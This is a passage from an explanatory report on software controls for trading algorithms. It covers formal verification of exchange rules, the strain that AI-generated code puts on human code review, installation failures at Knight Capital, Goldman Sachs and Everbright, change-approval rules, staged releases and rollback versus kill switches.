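Verification has found faults in the rules of a real trading venue. In January 2015, the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay more than $14.4 million to settle SEC (2015) charges over its US dark pool, including a charge that it had failed to tell all users about one type of order. That June, UBS filed a description of how the pool ranked orders. Imandra's developers turned the description into a formal model and found that the ranking was not transitive. It could put order A ahead of B and B ahead of C without putting A ahead of C, so an order's place in the queue might depend on which orders the system compared first. A person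 could read each ranking rule, find it reasonable and still miss this. The developers worked from public documents, so the live system may have behaved differently.

Academic researchers have since proved the correctness of programs that match buyers with sellers in auctions. *Double Auctions* (2024), which calls Passmore and Ignatovich's *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017) influential, needed about 450 lemmas and theorems and 9,000 lines of proof code. An earlier project, *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021), compared a proven program's results with data from a real exchange. It relied on a theorem that any two matchings that are fair and optimal, in a precise sense, trade the same quantity of each order. If the exchange's quantities differ from the program's, the exchange's matching is not both fair and optimal, and nobody has to see the exchange's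 code to find this out.

*Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) proposes a similar method for trading algorithms. A firm would prove that a model of the algorithm obeys the rules, generate tests from the model, and keep comparing the live algorithm's behaviour with the model's. This would help show that the program in production is still the one reviewers approved.

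Ignatovich and Passmore found that checking one fairness rule for a simple exchange involved more than 400,000 separate cases, far too many to check by hand. But they go too far when they blame the breakdown of trading systems on a reliance on testing, since some failures, such as Citigroup's $444 billion basket, did not come from a faulty algorithm. A proof also shows only that the code follows a stated rule, and the rule itself may be wrong. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026) notes that counterexamples often reveal missing assumptions or errors in the specification. Reviewers therefore still have to read and question the rules, although these are usually much shorter than the code.

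### When AI writes the code

Careful reading takes time, and AI can now write code much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of changes per developer using AI. The company met the target in ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

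The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of changes with | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

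A trading firm could face the same pressure. In the firm with 40 algorithms, reviewers could spend six hours on each of 20 major changes a week. If the firm had three times as many changes of every kind and 50% more reviewers, they could spend only about two and a quarter hours on each major change.

Reviewers at the software company did scrutinize AI's work. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to release. The problem was the number of changes. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

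The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good substitutes for human ones, or perhaps the human reviewers had never caught many serious bugs. Either would be encouraging, but He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and incidents. They looked for follow-up fixes within 14 days, whereas Citigroup's disabled control went unnoticed for four months. A trading firm also cannot undo a share purchase the way a software company can often undo a bad change.

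Reducing bugs would not by itself preserve control either. If one AI writes a change, another reviews it and a person approves it without comment, perhaps nobody at the firm can explain how the program will behave. Even if the code works well, the firm would then fail to meet the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand the system.

Some financial firms already use AI reviewers. Wealthfront's *Experiments with AI Code Review* describes one that the online investment firm built for a codebase of more than 20 million lines, most of them tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed research questions about each change and sent other AI agents to look for the answers. This could work better than review by a tired person who reads only the lines that changed. But an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, and neither can take into account that the client wanted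 60,000 shares unless someone has written it down.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go out without a human reviewer, and tracking the code that people no longer read. A trading firm could leave display tools to AI reviewers, require named people to read anything that can affect an order, and slow its releases when those people fall behind. Types and proofs would also help, because a compiler checks the ten-thousandth line as thoroughly as the first. Reviewers might then read a page of rules that the program has been proven to satisfy instead of 5,000 lines of code. They would have to read that page very carefully, because if the rules left out the size of the client's order, a program that never stops buying would pass.

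## Losses from installing and configuring approved systems

Approval of a trading program applies to its orders only if the program in production is the one that reviewers approved, with the settings and environment they expected. A server may lack some of the code, a setting may have the wrong value, or the right program may run in the wrong environment, such as a live system that still reads test data.

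### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares that year, lost more than $460 million because code was missing from one server. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years. The order settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders and sent them to market. One of its features, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped it when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. It did not retest Power Peg after the move, so it did not discover that the feature would no longer stop when an order was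 complete.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new program for retail investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part, and meant it to replace Power Peg. To mark the orders, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no field, that had formerly switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" sent an order to the new program on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

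Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The first signs of trouble were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 on 1 August, before the market opened. They named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

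When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which behaved like the imaginary algorithm that never stops buying. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, all unintentionally.

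Knight's trades also affected other investors, giving some worse prices than they would otherwise have had and others better ones. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### The repair that spread the fault

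Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it.

Removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly left them with Power Peg while flagged orders were still arriving. Returning to the previous version is a standard remedy when trading goes wrong just after a release, but this old version had been safe only as long as nobody sent it an order with that flag. If the orders were spread evenly over the servers, the proportion going wrong would have risen from one in eight to all of them. The SEC gave no time for the removal, so its order does not show how much of the loss came afterwards.

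Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause was, but Knight had no guidance telling its technology staff when to do this. A technician who disconnects a large broker's main router at 9:35 in the morning without instructions takes a considerable personal risk.

### Why installing in stages revealed nothing

Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages. This should be safer than installing it everywhere at once, because a fault can show up on the first server before the others have the code. It did not help here because the exchange's program started only on 1 August. Until then there were no eligible orders, and presumably nothing carried the reused flag. All eight servers therefore began handling the new orders live on the same morning.

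Staff who watched only the newly changed servers would have missed the dangerous one, which had not been changed and had handled ordinary orders with the old code for years. For several days, only some servers were supposed to have the new code, so a difference between them would not have looked odd. Knight could usefully have compared the servers after the copying was finished and before the market opened on 1 August. It could also have sent one flagged order for a made-up test stock through each server and checked whether it stopped.

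### Where the chain could have broken

Several checks could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

| What went wrong | Check that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| Power Peg stayed on the servers after 2003 | Delete code that the firm has retired |
| Nobody tested it after the 2005 change | Run an order through the old feature and see whether it stops |
| Knight reused the old flag | Choose a new one, which Power Peg would not respond to |
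| One server missed the new code | A second technician, or an automatic comparison of the servers |
| Nobody acted on 97 e-mails | Send such errors to the staff who monitor the systems |
| The router traded far more than customers had ordered | Compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Unwanted positions grew into billions of dollars | A firm-wide limit that blocks further orders |
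| Staff removed the correct code | A rule to disconnect a malfunctioning router first |

The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also pointed out that Knight had no protocol for retesting Power Peg in 2005. Retesting is a less dependable remedy, because few people will test a feature that nobody has used for two years. Deleting the code is a better habit, but it needs care, because Knight was by then using Power Peg's counter in another application.

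Comparing the number of orders sent out with the number received would have caught the fault, whatever its cause. This check has to run outside the code it checks, because Power Peg's own counter had stopped working. Knight's price control, which kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best market price, did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. A limit on the size of each child order would have helped little, because the average trade was for about 100 shares.

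A firm-wide limit would have acted later but still prevented most of the loss. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the surplus shares built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing ones had come from.

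### Goldman Sachs and a wrong setting

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 wrongly priced orders to US options exchanges in less than an hour. The firm had just introduced a system to match its own potential trades with clients' orders. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, these potential trades were only indications of interest. They were supposed to stay inside Goldman's matching engine until a suitable client order arrived, and to go to an exchange only as part of a matched pair.

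According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error in one of Goldman's order routers turned the indications into live orders, all priced at $1. If one of those orders offered to sell an option worth $5 a share, the buyer would gain $400 at Goldman's expense, because each contract covers 100 shares.

Goldman had limits that could have stopped the orders. But its price checks allowed a much wider range of prices before the market opened than during the day, and the daytime settings would have intercepted thousands of the $1 orders. Circuit breakers also blocked outgoing messages when there were too many, but an employee in Mission Control, a unit that watched the trading systems, lifted the blocks several times. The employee believed they had the authority to do this, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). ThinkAdvisor's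 *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that Goldman had switched to the new system the day before without telling Mission Control.

Monitoring staff who don't know that a new system went live yesterday may assume that a sudden flood of messages means the limit is too tight for a busy morning. Knowing about the release gives them a reason to take the messages seriously. Telling them takes almost no effort, and RTS 6 now requires it in Europe.

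About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, which reduced its loss to $38 million. The SEC found that Goldman's written policy on software changes left out several precautions that would probably have prevented the incident. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

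### Everbright's untested button

Four days before Goldman's mistake, the Chinese broker Everbright Securities sent 23.4 billion yuan of unintended buy orders to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. In this case, the firm appears to have installed the program it meant to, but the program was faulty.

Everbright was trading an exchange-traded fund, whose units investors can buy and sell like shares, against the 180 companies whose shares the fund holds. When the units cost more than the shares, a trader can buy the shares, swap them for units and sell the units at a profit. On 16 August 2013, a trader wanted to repeat orders for shares in 24 of the companies, which the program had failed to buy. According to *光大乌龙指*, an account by Ouyang (欧阳), a finance academic at Peking University, the trader asked a programmer how the "re-order" button worked, and the programmer pressed it to demonstrate. The button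 called the wrong function, and instead of the missing shares the program ordered 24 complete baskets of all 180 companies' shares, each worth about a billion yuan.

The trader's limit was 80 million yuan. The orders totaled almost 300 times that amount, but a second bug let them through. The program sent 26,082 orders in two seconds, and 7.27 billion yuan of them traded before staff could cancel the rest. The exchange's main index rose by almost 6% within about two minutes.

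The Shanghai Stock Exchange could not easily have stopped this. Its *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* explains that every order complied with the exchange's rules on price and quantity. The exchange's systems could not distinguish the orders from those of 100,000 Everbright clients each spending 70,000 yuan.

*Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports that China's securities regulator blamed Everbright's error on insufficient testing. Everbright had begun designing the system in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days. The department that ran it had never been part of the firm's risk control system. According to Ouyang, nobody had tested the re-order function.

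Comparing the live program with the released one would have shown no difference, because both had the bug. Everbright therefore failed more in testing than in installation. But its production environment lacked the firm's own risk controls, and anyone approving the release should have asked which limits would apply once the program was live.

### The wrong environment

In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its market-making desks generated live quotes from test data. Knight had used the data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and the desk was still using it on Monday morning. The quoting program worked correctly, but the prices it used had nothing to do with the market.

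Knight responded by limiting the program to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding the test data to a checklist. These changes were sensible but applied only to that system. The SEC criticised the firm for not asking whether its controls would stop wrong orders from other systems, and for having no way to detect that a system was using old data.

On 24 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange ran its main and backup systems at the same time by mistake. The main system then treated the opening auctions for more than 2,800 securities as already finished and never held them, according to Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9m for Opening Auction Glitch* (2026). The SEC issued its order in March 2026. A trading firm has different duties from an exchange, but it could also leave a backup running.

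| Event | What was wrong | Kind of fault | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, October 2011 | Test data left in a live quoting system | Wrong environment | Nearly $7.5 million |
| Knight, August 2012 | New code absent from one of eight servers | Missing code | More than $460 million |
| Everbright, August 2013 | A button called the wrong function | Faulty code, with limits missing from its environment | Unclear |
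| Goldman Sachs, August 2013 | A router turned indications into orders | Wrong setting | $38 million |
| New York Stock Exchange, January 2023 | Main and backup systems both running | Wrong environment | $9 million penalty |

The error's cost to Everbright is unclear because the firm sold fund units and index futures that afternoon to protect itself. By Ouyang's rough estimate, its position might have shown a profit of more than 50 million yuan at the close, while small investors who had bought at the top lost more than 4%. The regulator treated the sales as insider trading because the market did not yet know about the error. It fined the firm 523 million yuan and banned four managers from the markets for life (Cai, 2013, *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*). Because the fine was for the sales, its size does not show how serious the software fault was.

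### Checking that the live program is the approved one

Firms can check for missing code automatically. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing even one letter of the file almost certainly produces a different hash. A firm can store the hash of every file in the approved release, recalculate the hashes on each server before the market opens, and refuse to start any server whose hashes do not match. At Knight, this check would have flagged the eighth server within seconds.

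Comparing the servers with one another would also have exposed it, but comparing each with the approved release is safer because that works even if all eight have the same wrong file. The check should cover the program in memory as well as the files on disk, because a server can keep running the old version until someone restarts it, even if the new one is already on its disk.

Settings need the same treatment as code, wherever the firm keeps them. Two Sigma locked its code but left its parameters in an open database. Even a complete comparison with the approved version won't catch an approved setting that was itself a mistake, as Goldman's may have been. A trial would be more likely to reveal the mistake. Staff could connect the newly configured system to a test exchange, enter one indication of interest, and check that the system sent no order.

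The program can check part of its environment itself. It can block trading if its latest price is more than a few seconds old, or if it is using test data while connected to a live exchange. A backup can wait to start trading until it has confirmed that the main system has stopped.

### Faults that never become public

These cases show how installation can go wrong, but not how often. The Shanghai Stock Exchange remarked that trading errors, including those caused by technical glitches, happen every day and that only the large ones attract attention. Calculating a failure rate would require counts of both faulty and sound installations, and firms publish neither.

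Public cases also make the controls look less effective than they are. Suppose 1,000 installations go wrong across the industry in a year, and limits stop 990 of them before they do much damage. Outsiders hear only about the other ten. The limits failed in all ten, so a reader might conclude that limits are nearly useless, even though they worked 99% of the time.

Luck and exchange rules affect which faults become large losses. American exchanges cancelled many of Goldman's trades, which reduced a possible loss of $500 million to $38 million. They also cancelled some of Knight's, but only those priced at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Shanghai exchange. The Shanghai exchange cancelled none of Everbright's trades.

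The cause of a fault may remain unknown to the public even after the fault itself is reported. LeapRate's *IG Securities Japan Order Fill Problem* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 some customers' orders at that broker filled at unintended prices or were delayed for about two hours. Missing code, a wrong setting or a bad price feed could each produce these symptoms, so outsiders can't identify the cause from the symptoms alone.

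### A technician's slip or an incomplete approval?

One view of Knight's failure is that the approval process had little to do with it. The new code worked correctly on all seven servers that had it, so a reviewer who approved it would have been right, but a technician failed to install it on one other server. McCallum (2023), in *The origins of an incident*, emphasises how ordinary each step was. Exchanges add new order types, developers reuse old code, and installations are occasionally incomplete. Each is usually harmless or mildly annoying, but at Knight they happened to combine. On this view the remedy is more careful technicians, and making reviewers responsible for installation too would only add paperwork.

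The individual lapses were ordinary, as McCallum says, which is a good reason to plan for them. Suppose technicians miss one in every thousand server installations. A firm with eight servers and 100 releases a year has 800 installations to make, so it has about a 55% chance of missing at least one during the year. If a colleague checks each installation and catches nine in ten omissions, the chance of an uncorrected omission falls to about 8%. An approval that assumes perfect installation will therefore be wrong fairly often at a busy firm, even if most omissions do no harm.

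The missed server was also dangerous only because Knight had designed the new code to reuse an old flag. If Knight had chosen a new flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored it or rejected the orders. Some customers would have missed out on the exchange's new program, and Knight would have been embarrassed. A reviewer could have found the danger before installation by asking what a server without the new code would do with a flagged order. That question is about the code as much as the installation, and a reviewer who reads only the new code has no reason to ask it.

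Knight's formal reviews mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The reviews did not cover whether the router could malfunction, how staff installed code, or what old code was still on the servers. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate on the firm's controls, but it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Neither the chief executive nor the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements noticed the error.

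An approval that ignores installation is better regarded as incomplete, even though the SEC identified the missing controls in hindsight and many firms with similar gaps presumably got through 2012 without incident. Reviewers can cover installation without copying the files themselves. They can approve an exact set of files and settings for a named list of servers, on condition that none of the servers trades until an automatic check confirms the match. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, because the check won't cover a server that isn't on it.

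## Change boards, staged releases, size limits and rollback

After reviewers approve a new version, someone still has to decide when it goes live, how much it may trade at first, and how to undo the release if something goes wrong. At many firms, a committee called a change advisory board, or change board, approves the timing and can hold a release back.

### What a change board sees

A change board consists mostly of people outside the team that wrote the change. At the pension fund's broker, it might include the staff who run the live systems, a security specialist, someone from risk, and people from desks whose systems connect to the one being changed. They usually see a request form, not the code. On the form, the team might write that version 12 of the execution algorithm will replace version 11 on eight servers after Friday's close, that it passed its tests, and that staff will reinstall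 version 11 if it fails.

Nobody could find a missing line of code from such a form. But a board can notice that an exchange is changing its data feed the same weekend, or that nobody has told the monitoring staff, as happened at Goldman Sachs. It can also reschedule a release that falls at a bad time. Doss, in *Production Engineering When Trading Billions of Dollars a Day*, a talk about supporting Jane Street's live systems, gives the example of not releasing software just before economic news that affects the desk using it.

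According to O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps*, the management framework behind formal change boards was meant for large, infrequent changes. A firm that makes 200 changes a week can't discuss each one in a meeting.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for the computer systems of banks, investment firms, trading venues and other financial businesses. Article 17 of a technical standard under the Act, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers change management. Firms must:

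- keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them;
- document each change's purpose, scope, timetable and expected outcome;
- test and finalise changes in a controlled way;
- identify how they would abort a change or recover from a failed one, and who would do it;
- have safeguards for emergency changes, and document, reassess and approve those changes afterwards.

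These duties apply to all changes to software, hardware and systems, including immaterial ones. The rule on independence is also stricter than RTS 6, which doesn't stop someone on the trading desk from authorising the desk's own algorithm. But the standard aims to keep systems available and data secure, so a firm could comply fully and still release an algorithm that trades badly. The standard also doesn't require a change board.

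The two sets of rules are hardest to reconcile for emergency changes. Suppose the broker finds a bug at 10:00 and has a repair ready by 10:20. The Act's standard allows approval after the repair is live. Article 5 of RTS 6 makes no such exception, so if the repair is a substantial update to an algorithm that sends orders, a designated person must authorise it first. The broker therefore needs someone with that authority available whenever it trades. Approval after release also gives less protection in trading than elsewhere. If the repair contains a new bug and buys 20,000 unwanted shares before the board meets, the board can decide whether to keep the repair, but it can't prevent those purchases.

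### Surveys of approval by outside boards

The best-known evidence on change boards comes from the State of DevOps surveys. In DevOps, the same teams write software and run it, usually with small and frequent releases. Forsgren, Humble and Kim used the surveys from 2014 to 2017 in their book *Accelerate* (2018). As quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, they found that approval by an outside manager or board was correlated with slower and less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed.

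DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) repeated the exercise with almost 1,000 respondents. (DORA is a research group within Google Cloud, unrelated to the EU act with the same initials.) Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups.

| Measure | Lowest group | Highest group |
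|---|---|---|
| How often they release | Once a month to once every six months | Several times a day |
| Time from finished code to release | One to six months | Less than a day |
| Time to restore service after a failure | A week to a month | Less than an hour |
| Changes that fail | 46–60% | 0–15% |

Two of these measures concern the speed of release, so the 2.6 figure partly reflects how the groups are defined. A board that delays every change by a month pushes its organisation towards the lowest group even if it prevents some failures. The failure rate matters more to a trading firm, and DORA found no evidence that formal approval lowered it. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow releases down and so make them larger and riskier.

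The survey's design can't show that boards cause any of this. It measured organisations only once, and Forsgren acknowledged in a 2016 talk that the research was neither longitudinal nor experimental. Some organisations set up a board because their releases keep failing, which would make boards look worse than they are. Respondents reported their own performance. The survey reached them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and most came from organisations already familiar with DevOps. Only 12% of them, about 120 people, worked in financial services. HackerNoon also criticises the group for not publishing its raw data.

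Forrester's *The New Change Management*, a commercial survey, found that sending every change to a board had no correlation with failure rates or availability, although good change management overall was associated with much better availability. Another commercial survey, by Octopus Deploy, which sells release management software, found that organisations using cross-department committees scored 40–60% lower on delivery than those with a complicated chain of approvals but no committee. Octopus Deploy suspects that the difficulty of scheduling committee meetings is the cause.

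DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague, rather than a board, review each change during development, with automatic tests to catch errors early. The board would instead coordinate teams and settle major trade-offs between speed and risk. EU firms may have trouble following this advice exactly, because a colleague on the same team probably belongs to the function that requested the change. A reviewer from another team would meet the independence rule without a meeting.

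### Do costlier errors justify a board?

Trading firms can reply that these surveys mostly cover software whose failures do little harm. Doss contrasts trading with a web service, where users can retry a failed request. When a trading firm offers a bad trade, other traders rush to accept it.

The reply has some merit. Suppose 1% of changes contain a serious fault and a board catches one in twenty of those faults. If a fault costs a website $20,000, reviewing a change saves $10 on average. If it costs a trading firm $20 million, the review saves $10,000, which pays for a fair amount of committee time. The DevOps survey could not have detected this benefit, because the board would lower the failure rate only from 1% to 0.95%, and the survey grouped all failure rates from 0% to 15% together.

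But when faults can lose more money, a board that makes them more likely also does more harm. If waiting for the weekly meeting makes releases larger, and this raises the chance of a serious fault from 1% to 1.1%, the expected loss rises by $20,000 a change, twice what the board saves. Jane Street found that reviewers could refuse a feature more easily once the firm stopped combining many changes into one release. The cost of errors is therefore a good reason to want strong review, but it doesn't show that a board provides it, and it is a better argument for limiting how much any new version can lose.

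### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a new version starts with a small part of the trading and gets more as it proves itself. The simplest preliminary is a shadow run, in which the program receives live data and calculates orders but does not send them. After that, the broker might proceed like this:

| Stage | Shares and exchanges | Largest order | Largest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 10 days | One share on one exchange | 100 shares | 2,000 shares |
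| Wider trial, 10 days | Twenty shares on two exchanges | 300 shares | 10,000 shares in each |
| Full use | All approved shares and exchanges | 500 shares | 100,000 shares in each |

Article 8 of RTS 6, headed "Controlled deployment of algorithms", requires firms to set limits before an algorithm goes live. The limits must cover the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the strategy's positions, and the number of venues it uses. The article doesn't specify figures or require the limits to start low and rise, so a firm could set them at full size on the first day. But the FCA found that the firms it reviewed released algorithms slowly and in phases, and that at some of them senior people approved each stage in writing.

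Firms can also divide a release by server or location. Trading Technologies, which supplies trading software, once introduced a change to its security certificates on a test system on 22 September, then in a simulation of its live system, and then in its New York data centres on 25 September. Most other centres followed on 2 October, and Hong Kong a week later. Starting with one server or data centre is a good way to find installation faults, but it does less to limit trading losses, because a single server may handle any client's order in any share. Starting with one share limits those losses more directly, but it won't reveal a fault in how the program handles bonds.

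During a staged release, part of the firm's trading still uses the old version, so staff can compare it with the new one. If purchases through version 12 cost more than similar ones through version 11 on the same days, a general rise in trading costs can't explain the difference. Staff should decide beforehand how large a difference would stop the release, because otherwise the developers may find a reason to excuse any result.

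### The most a pilot can lose

The loss from an unwanted position depends on its size and on how far the price moves before someone closes it. The pilot's limit of 2,000 shares at $25 is worth $50,000. Suppose the share typically moves 2% in a day of 390 minutes. Price moves grow roughly with the square root of time, so a typical move over ten minutes is about 0.32% (2% × √(10/390)). To be cautious, the broker plans for a move three times as large:

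| Time until staff close the position | Price move planned for | Loss on 2,000 shares | Loss on 60,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.96% | $480 | $14,400 |
| 1 hour | 2.4% | $1,180 | $35,300 |
| 1 day | 6% | $3,000 | $90,000 |

A position limit does not cap the loss from a program that keeps buying and selling. Suppose a fault makes the pilot buy 100 shares at $25.01 and sell them at $24.99 every second. It never holds more than 100 shares, but it loses $2 a second, which is $1,200 in ten minutes and $46,800 in a trading day. The daily loss is nearly the full value of the largest position it may hold. A limit of 500 orders a day would stop it after 250 purchases and 250 sales, with a loss of $500. With both limits, and ten minutes to close any position, the broker should plan for a loss of at most about $980.

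Even this figure isn't a true maximum, since a share can fall 20% on bad news before anyone can sell. The calculation also assumes that the limits work and apply to the whole strategy. If eight servers each enforce their own limit of 2,000 shares, the strategy can hold 16,000.

### What a small pilot cannot reveal

A firm can learn little from a successful pilot about how much large orders will move prices. By the square-root law, the fund's purchase of 60,000 shares raises the price by about 4.4 cents, while a pilot purchase of 600 raises it by only 0.44 cents. If the buyer paid the full increase on every share, it would add about $2.60 to the cost of the pilot and about $2,600 to the cost of the full purchase. A developer who multiplied the pilot's figure by 100, because the full order is 100 times as large, would expect only $260. The middle stage gives the firm a second data point for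 estimating how fast this cost rises with order size.

A pilot is also likely to miss rare events. If a kind of panic happens on one trading day in 250, a ten-day pilot has only a 4% chance of including one. By the 3/n rule, even 20 days without a failure are consistent with failures on up to about 15% of days. Loads vary widely too. In *Swapping the Engine out of a Moving Race Car* (2022), an episode of Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads, the developer Ella Ehrlich estimated that the busiest day of a year could bring five times the normal activity. Her team wants the firm's central system for recording trades to cope with at least twice the load of the worst day so far. A pilot on quiet days can't test that, so the firm has to generate the load artificially.

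Finally, a pilot doesn't test functions that nobody has switched on. Knight's new code sat on its servers for days before any order used it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* describes a Google Cloud fault that appeared only two weeks after the company had installed the code. Google said that a feature flag, a setting that turns a function on for a few users at a time, would have let staff catch the fault in testing. The post questions this, because a flag helps only if someone then makes the faulty code run. A trading firm should therefore count a pilot's days from when a function is first used, and deliberately trigger functions that ordinary trading seldom needs, such as recovery from a lost connection.

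### Why rollback is hard

A website's owner can often recover from a failed release by restoring the old version, but a trading firm that does this still owns whatever the new version bought. If version 12 of the fund's algorithm has bought 23,000 shares by mistake, reinstalling version 11 doesn't sell them, and selling them may move the price against the firm.

The old version also has to take over the new version's records. In a blog post on releasing trading systems, Padala warns that after 20 minutes of live trading, the database contains entries that the new version created and the old version must reconcile. Suppose version 12 correctly buys 23,000 of the fund's 60,000 shares before it fails. Version 11 stored the number of shares bought, but version 12 stores the number left to buy, 37,000, in the same field. After the rollback, version 11 reads this as 37,000 bought, buys another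 23,000 and stops. The fund ends up with 46,000 shares, 14,000 too few, even though version 11 is running exactly as reviewers approved it.

Developers can avoid this by changing the format in two releases. The first release reads both formats but still writes the old one. After it has run safely for a while, the second release starts writing the new format. Developers can then roll back either release by one step, because the version before it can read everything in the database.

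Keeping many versions compatible takes continuing work. Ehrlich describes how Jane Street's trade-recording system sends data to hundreds of other programs, many of them critical to trading, so the team can't change the format in ways that break them. For years the team fitted new kinds of events into old categories. For example, an order that an exchange had rejected appeared as an invented order followed by a message closing it. Old programs could still read the data, but people had to know that some of the orders were invented.

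An exchange can also prevent a rollback by retiring the only message format that a firm's older software can use. But a new format may be optional. When Brazil's exchange B3 planned to introduce new order message formats in waves in February and March 2026, Trading Technologies told customers in its *System Admin News & Updates* that its software would stay on the current format because the upgrade was not mandatory.

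Stopping a program partway through a trade can create a new risk. Suppose a firm is buying $10 million of shares and selling $10 million of index futures, so that a fall in the market costs it little. Staff stop the program after it has bought $6 million of shares and sold $2 million of futures. If the market then falls 1%, the firm loses $60,000 on the shares and makes only $20,000 on the futures. With the program off, someone has to decide whether to sell $4 million more futures or $4 million of the shares. Restarting can also be awkward. Doss explains that when one of Jane Street's order programs halts, it rejects new orders, and the trading system needs its own logic to resend them.

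### Kill switch or rollback?

A kill switch stops the trading, while a rollback restarts it with different software.

| | Kill switch | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Open orders | Cancels them | Leaves them open unless staff cancel them first |
| Shares already bought | Remain | Remain |
| Trading afterwards | None until staff restart it | Resumes with the old version |
| Need to know the cause? | No | Yes |
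| Main danger | Half-finished hedges and missed trades | An old version that misreads new records or settings |

A rollback also helps only if the new version caused the problem. Doss describes a realistic incident based on several real ones. Staff finish releasing a new version of an order program at 7:15. At 9:31, just after the market opens, traders get alerts that their trades look too profitable, which often means a price is wrong. A minute later the program halts itself. The new release changed how the program writes prices, so it seems the likely cause, but other order programs have the same change and raise no alerts. Traders then report that their market data looks old. The exchange had moved some shares to a new data feed, the firm had missed the notice, and a bug in code that had never run before presented yesterday's closing prices as current. Rolling back the order program would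 have restarted trading on the same wrong prices.

The automatic halt worked without anyone knowing the cause, which is the best reason to stop first and consider a rollback afterwards. Continuing to trade with a serious fault can lose far more than stopping, though the expense of stopping is the usual objection. In Signals and Threads' *Solving Puzzles in Production* (2024), Liora Friedberg of Jane Street gives a made-up but plausible figure for a problem with the order programs, which might cost a million dollars in ten minutes. The host adds that most such losses are profits the firm misses while it can't trade. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute halt at Friedberg's figure would have cost as much as six seconds of its faulty trading. For a minor fault, such as purchases that run slightly slowly, a firm may reasonably let current orders finish and restore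 the old version after the close.

A kill switch can also fail if the exchange does not accept its cancellations. Doss recalls that in December 2005 a trader at the Japanese broker Mizuho offered about 600,000 shares at one yen each instead of one share at about 600,000 yen. The trader tried to cancel immediately, but the exchange did not accept the cancellation, and Mizuho lost 27 billion yen.

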